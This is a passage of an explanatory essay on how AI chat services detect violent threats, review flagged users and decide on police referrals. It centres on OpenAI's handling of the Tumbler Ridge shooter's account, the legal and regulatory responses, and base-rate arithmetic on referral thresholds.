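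Reading a conversation isn't the same as searching a picture, so the figures don't carry over directly. If the effect is similar, though, the second model helps by raising the share of real threats among the cases people review. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases left for people are real threats, in addition to the nine the model wrongly filtered out. Without the model, reviewers would be looking for 59 threats among 10,000 messages (0.6%), and with it they are looking for 50 among 1,000 (5%). An "undo" button that works for an hour or so would be easy to add.

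Human reviewers can also reverse a correct automated decision. A lawsuit alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account. According to the complaint, a safety team member reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account, although one conversation was titled "Violence list expansion" and the chats named people the user was stalking.

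These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the classifier worked correctly and human review reversed its result. Having a second reviewer check reversals would add very little work, because a service reverses far fewer suspensions than it reviews messages.

All these errors can affect later cases if the service retrains its classifier on reviewers' decisions. When reviewers mostly follow the score, retraining teaches the classifier to repeat its own mistakes. Their decisions also cover only messages that scored between 0.6 and 0.9, so the classifier learns nothing about threats it scored at 0.3. The service should also train on a random sample of low-scoring messages, labelled by people who haven't seen the scores.

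### Article 14 and reviewers who can only agree

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For remote biometric identification, two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

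Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how many cases one person may handle or how much time they must have for each. Like the logging duties, these rules don't apply yet.

The Digital Services Act already has a narrower rule. When users complain about a moderation decision, an online platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. This is a weak requirement, because one employee who approves 900 automated answers in a morning arguably supervises all of them.

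The main objection to human review is that a reviewer without time or authority only approves what the machine has already decided. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. The company can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

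Reviewers can lack authority even when they have plenty of time. The Decoder reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police about a user who later became the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, but management decided against it. The people who knew the case best could raise concerns internally but could not make the decision. There are good reasons to leave such a serious decision to senior staff, but the record should then show what the reviewers recommended, who overruled them and why.

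The objection applies strongly to a company that cites human review as proof that its decisions are sound. It is a weaker reason to abolish review, because a classifier that can't distinguish a tribunal date from an attack would then handle the message about Friday. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it, and chat services could do the same.

The share of cases in which reviewers overrule the classifier isn't enough to show whether they judge cases independently. A share of 1% could mean that they approve everything or that the classifier is excellent. To find out, a service with 14 reviewers a day could mix 50 old cases with known answers into the normal queue and show a false score with each, without telling the reviewers which cases they are. If the reviewers follow the false score in 45 of them, they add almost nothing to the classifier,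 and the service should give them more time per case before it tells anyone that a person checks its decisions.

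## When a case is referred to the police

If a reviewer decides that the man writing about Friday really means to hurt his former boss, the service can suspend his account, but that doesn't make the boss any safer. To protect the boss, the service has to make a referral, which means passing the case to someone outside the company, here the police.

Companies also hand over data when the police ask for it. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). From January to June 2026, it counted 146 government requests for content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. In these cases the authorities already have somebody or something to ask about, whereas in a referral the company has to decide for itself whether a user's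 messages justify contacting the police. OpenAI has published only a summary of its criteria for this decision.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's decision not to tell the police when it banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 has drawn the most scrutiny. On 10 February 2026, the account's user shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

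In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had not referred a user's account to the police. After an automated system detected the account, OpenAI sent it to human review to determine whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether the account warranted a referral. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account, but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

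OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but it discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police. The letter gives no dates for this account, so it is unclear whether she opened it to get around the ban.

OpenAI has confirmed that much, but most of what is known about the discussion inside the company comes from other sources. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chats included scenarios of gun violence. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a paper from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, states that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that June. O'Leary's letter does not say how many times they were flagged. It also does not mention the reports that about a dozen employees knew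 of the account and that some wanted to call the police.

The people suing OpenAI claim, McIntyre reports, that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has tested this claim yet.

If the claim is true, the two employees and the company may have agreed about the facts. A reviewer can find a threat credible without seeing any sign that it is imminent, and the threshold O'Leary describes required both. The employees may have thought that the account met the threshold, in which case OpenAI needed a clearer definition of "imminent". Or they may have thought that the threshold was wrong for a case like this, and then OpenAI needed a different criterion. A reason code on the decision, along with the reviewers' recommendation, would show which they thought.

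### From planning to risk

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria. O'Leary writes that the company began working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine them. The new criteria are more flexible, because a person may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary states that OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

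In April 2026, OpenAI published a summary of its criteria for notifying the police. It does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". O'Leary's account of the old threshold used the same adjectives but referred to "planning" rather than "risk". This could be a large change, because someone who is furious and armed can be a risk without having a plan.

The change could also be smaller than it looks, because the two phrases may not come from the text that reviewers use. The wording of the old threshold comes from a letter written eight months after the decision and about two weeks after the shooting. Outsiders can compare versions of OpenAI's Model Spec word by word, but for the referral criteria they have only a phrase for each version and the company's description of the difference.

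The statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is in effect a replay of one case under a new version of the policy. It is an important admission but weak evidence that the new criteria work, because the people who made this judgement knew how the case had ended, and it is very hard to set that knowledge aside when reading the conversation. A better test would give the conversation to outside reviewers who don't recognise it, mixed in with those of 50 other users banned for violence. This would also show how many of the other 50 the reviewers would refer to the police under the new criteria, which matters because a rule that referred every banned user would have caught this one too.

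The date of the change also matters, because if the new criteria were in force before the attack on 10 February, say by December 2025, OpenAI could have used them to recheck the accounts it had banned but not referred, and it might have found this one in time. "Several months ago" suggests that work on the criteria had begun by December, but they may have been finished later. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any recheck of old cases.

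### One review and two decisions

The Tumbler Ridge review produced two decisions under two different policy texts, and each needs its own log entry. A decision not to refer a case is easy to lose track of because no action follows it.

Suppose a reviewer at the invented service reads the rest of the conversation about Friday. The man has asked what time his former boss leaves the office, but he hasn't mentioned a weapon or any other means. Version 1 of the service's referral criteria requires a target, a means and a time. The service should then store two entries:

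| Field | Decision on the policy | Decision on referral |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did he break the ban on threats? | Should the police know about him? |
| Text applied | Safety policy, version 3 | Referral criteria, version 1 |
| Reviewer's recommendation | Suspend | Refer |
| Final decision | Suspend | Do not refer |
| Decided by | Second reviewer | Head of safety |
| Reason code | THREAT_OF_VIOLENCE | NO_MEANS_STATED |

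The right-hand column shows that the head of safety overruled the reviewer and why. It also shows a problem with version 1, under which a man who names his victim and the day can avoid referral by not mentioning a knife.

The service then adopts version 2, which requires only an identifiable target and some sign of preparation. The question about the office would now be enough for a referral. Old decisions normally stand when the policy changes, but the danger may remain in a case that was not referred. So whenever the service loosens its referral criteria, staff should search the stored decisions for codes like NO_MEANS_STATED and review those cases. If the log contained only "violation, account banned", they would have to reread every banned account.

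This reduces users' privacy because the service has to keep the conversations of people it decided not to report. In February 2026, OpenAI evidently still had enough material to reconsider a decision from June 2025.

### Lawsuits, an inquiry and a bill

OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting, from victims' families, survivors, the province of British Columbia and the local school district. Thirty of them were new at the beginning of September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

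The central legal question is whether a company that runs a chatbot has a duty to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. McIntyre reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a motion filed on 18 November that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists. They also argue that the US constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

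The California case is presumably *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, decided in 1976. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. He later killed the woman he had spoken about. So a referral may not prevent an attack, and nobody can know what the Canadian police would have done with a report in June 2025.

A duty that depends on what reviewers knew could also encourage a company to reduce its liability by reviewing fewer cases or by telling reviewers not to write down recommendations. Courts or lawmakers who create such a duty would be wise to require companies to keep records too.

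Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's decision against the conversation. OpenAI is trying to keep thousands of the user's messages sealed in the California court. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the provincial supreme court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). There can be good reasons to keep such chats from the public, such as the risk of imitators, but they are weaker reasons to keep them from a privacy regulator.

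Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots and create a commission to enforce them, according to the government's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would have to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police when users pose a risk to others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). If they have to report every dated version of the full text, the commission could make the comparison that outsiders can't make now.

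The bill would not oblige companies to call the police. Sharma said in June that her government had asked for a requirement to report violent content and that the bill lacks one (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). A company could therefore set a very high threshold for calling the police and still comply by reporting that threshold.

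### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in a post that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) gives the fullest account of the post in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* and points out how little detail it included. OpenAI didn't break the number down by country or agency, and it gave no figures for arrests, charges or any earlier quarter.

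Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the looser criteria affected referrals. If the company made 20 referrals in the third quarter of 2025, the number has risen sharply, whereas 180 would suggest that the new wording made little difference. Even with both figures, a rise could come from more users, a better classifier or more reviewers. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the wording by reassessing a sample of 2025 cases under the 2026 criteria and publishing how many more it would refer.

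OpenAI links to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to the second report, he was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The police arrested the man and held him for 54 days. He was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

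If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious whether or not he is guilty, because a message's meaning can depend on the question it answers. "I'd do it at night, when he's asleep" could describe a real plan if the question was "What are you planning?" or a fictional one if it was "How does your villain kill the king?" A referral should therefore contain both sides of the conversation, just as a decision record should contain everything the classifier received.

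The dates are also slightly awkward for OpenAI, because the referral can't be one of the 200. Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, so the referral came in the second quarter at the latest.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to including particular figures.

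The same post announced steps that stop short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Each of these decisions has its own criterion, so the first six-monthly report will be much more useful if it counts them separately.

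### How many flags would be right

Very few users of a large chatbot are planning violence, so most of the users flagged by even an excellent detector are not planning any. The share of users who are planning violence is called the base rate.

Suppose an invented service has 500 million users, and 1,000 of them are really planning an attack. The service's system catches 80% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of everybody else. Then

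right flags = 0.8 × 1,000 = 800

wrong flags = 499,999,000 / 100,000 ≈ 5,000

share of flags that are right = 800 / 5,800 ≈ 14%

If the service forwarded every flag, about six out of seven people it reported to the police would have planned nothing.

One wrong flag per 100,000 users is also a very optimistic assumption. If each user sends 1,000 messages and the errors are independent, the system can wrongly flag only one harmless message in 100 million to meet it.

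The result depends heavily on the numbers, so it helps to change them one at a time. In the last row, reviewers read all the flags from the first row and confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the incorrect ones.

| Case | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Only 100 real planners | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Lower threshold: 90% caught, one in 20,000 others flagged | 900 | 25,000 | 3.5% |
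| As above, after human review | 720 | 250 | 74% |

Lowering the threshold catches another 100 planners but also flags another 20,000 innocent people, or 200 for each additional planner. Human review improves accuracy far more, but it screens out 80 of the planners the system had caught. The Tumbler Ridge account would be among those 80, because the system flagged it and it was then screened out at review.

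### Whether to lower the threshold

The best reason for a lower threshold is that the police can find out things a chat company can't, such as whether somebody owns a gun or whether a neighbour has complained about threats. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer might alarm an officer who has been to the house twice. If the company has to be nearly sure before it calls, nobody combines the conversation with what the police know. Failing to report a real threat is also a worse error than reporting a harmless conversation, because it can lead to a murder, whereas a mistaken police visit is usually over in an hour.

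The obvious objection is wrongful police contact, which is usually over in an hour but can last much longer. If the Brazilian farmer turns out to be innocent, he spent 54 days in custody over things he typed into a chatbot. A visit from armed officers can also go badly wrong, especially when the person is in a mental health crisis. And with 25,000 wrong reports a year, the police would soon stop taking any reports seriously, including the 900 correct ones.

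The base-rate calculation is a very strong argument against forwarding automatic flags, but a much weaker one against a lower threshold after human review. The June 2025 account had already been through review, and OpenAI considered it bad enough to ban. People who are really planning violence must be far more common among such accounts than among users in general, though how much more common is unknown. OpenAI also hasn't published how many accounts it bans for violence, so outsiders can't estimate how many innocent people a rule like "refer everyone banned for violence" would affect.

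Privacy is a harder problem, particularly if the law makes referrals compulsory. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. OpenAI's classifiers already scan these conversations, so a duty to report would add only the last step, but that step would let the police learn about them. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the Charter protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, and a company that must scan chats and report what it finds starts to look like part of the police. Voluntary referrals in a handful of grave cases would avoid most of this problem, but the company would still set the threshold.

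People may also stop asking for help. A man who is frightened by his thoughts of hurting his former boss might tell a chatbot before he tells anyone else, and the chatbot might calm him down or persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects it to call the police, he will probably keep quiet, so there will be no conversation to flag and no chance to talk him out of violence.

There is some evidence for this from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states with different laws after the Tarasoff decision and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of state-level data, and states that adopt such laws may differ in other ways. Chatbot users also differ from patients, since many have never thought about who can read their messages. Still,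 the estimated effect was the opposite of what the laws intended, so more reporting does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

Some people would let lawmakers set the threshold. Eby supports a national threshold that would require AI companies to report people who plot or threaten violence, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks such a duty should be considered but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). CKOM reports that she also expects a legal threshold would probably be similar to the one OpenAI says it had in 2025. If she is right, a law passed before the shooting might not have changed OpenAI's decision about the account.

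A company could also tell somebody other than the police. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, a commentary on the case, calls for an independent body to assess threats, so that AI companies don't have to make clinical judgements they aren't equipped for. It also calls for clearer privacy rules for such disclosures. The body's staff could include psychologists, who could review 1,000 doubtful cases without sending police to each person's home, though they would still read a lot of private conversations. In April, OpenAI was preparing to let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. That could work well for somebody in distress, but it is risky when a user threatens others, because the trusted contact may be the person in danger.

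On balance, there is a better case for a lower threshold when trained people have found a case serious, and a strong case against automatic reports. How much lower the threshold should be depends on numbers that no company has published. A service could collect them by asking the police what came of each referral and storing the answer with the decision record. If 150 of 200 referrals led officers to a weapon or a written plan, the threshold is probably too high, because there are likely to be more such people just below it. If only two did, the service is sending the police to many people who were just angry.
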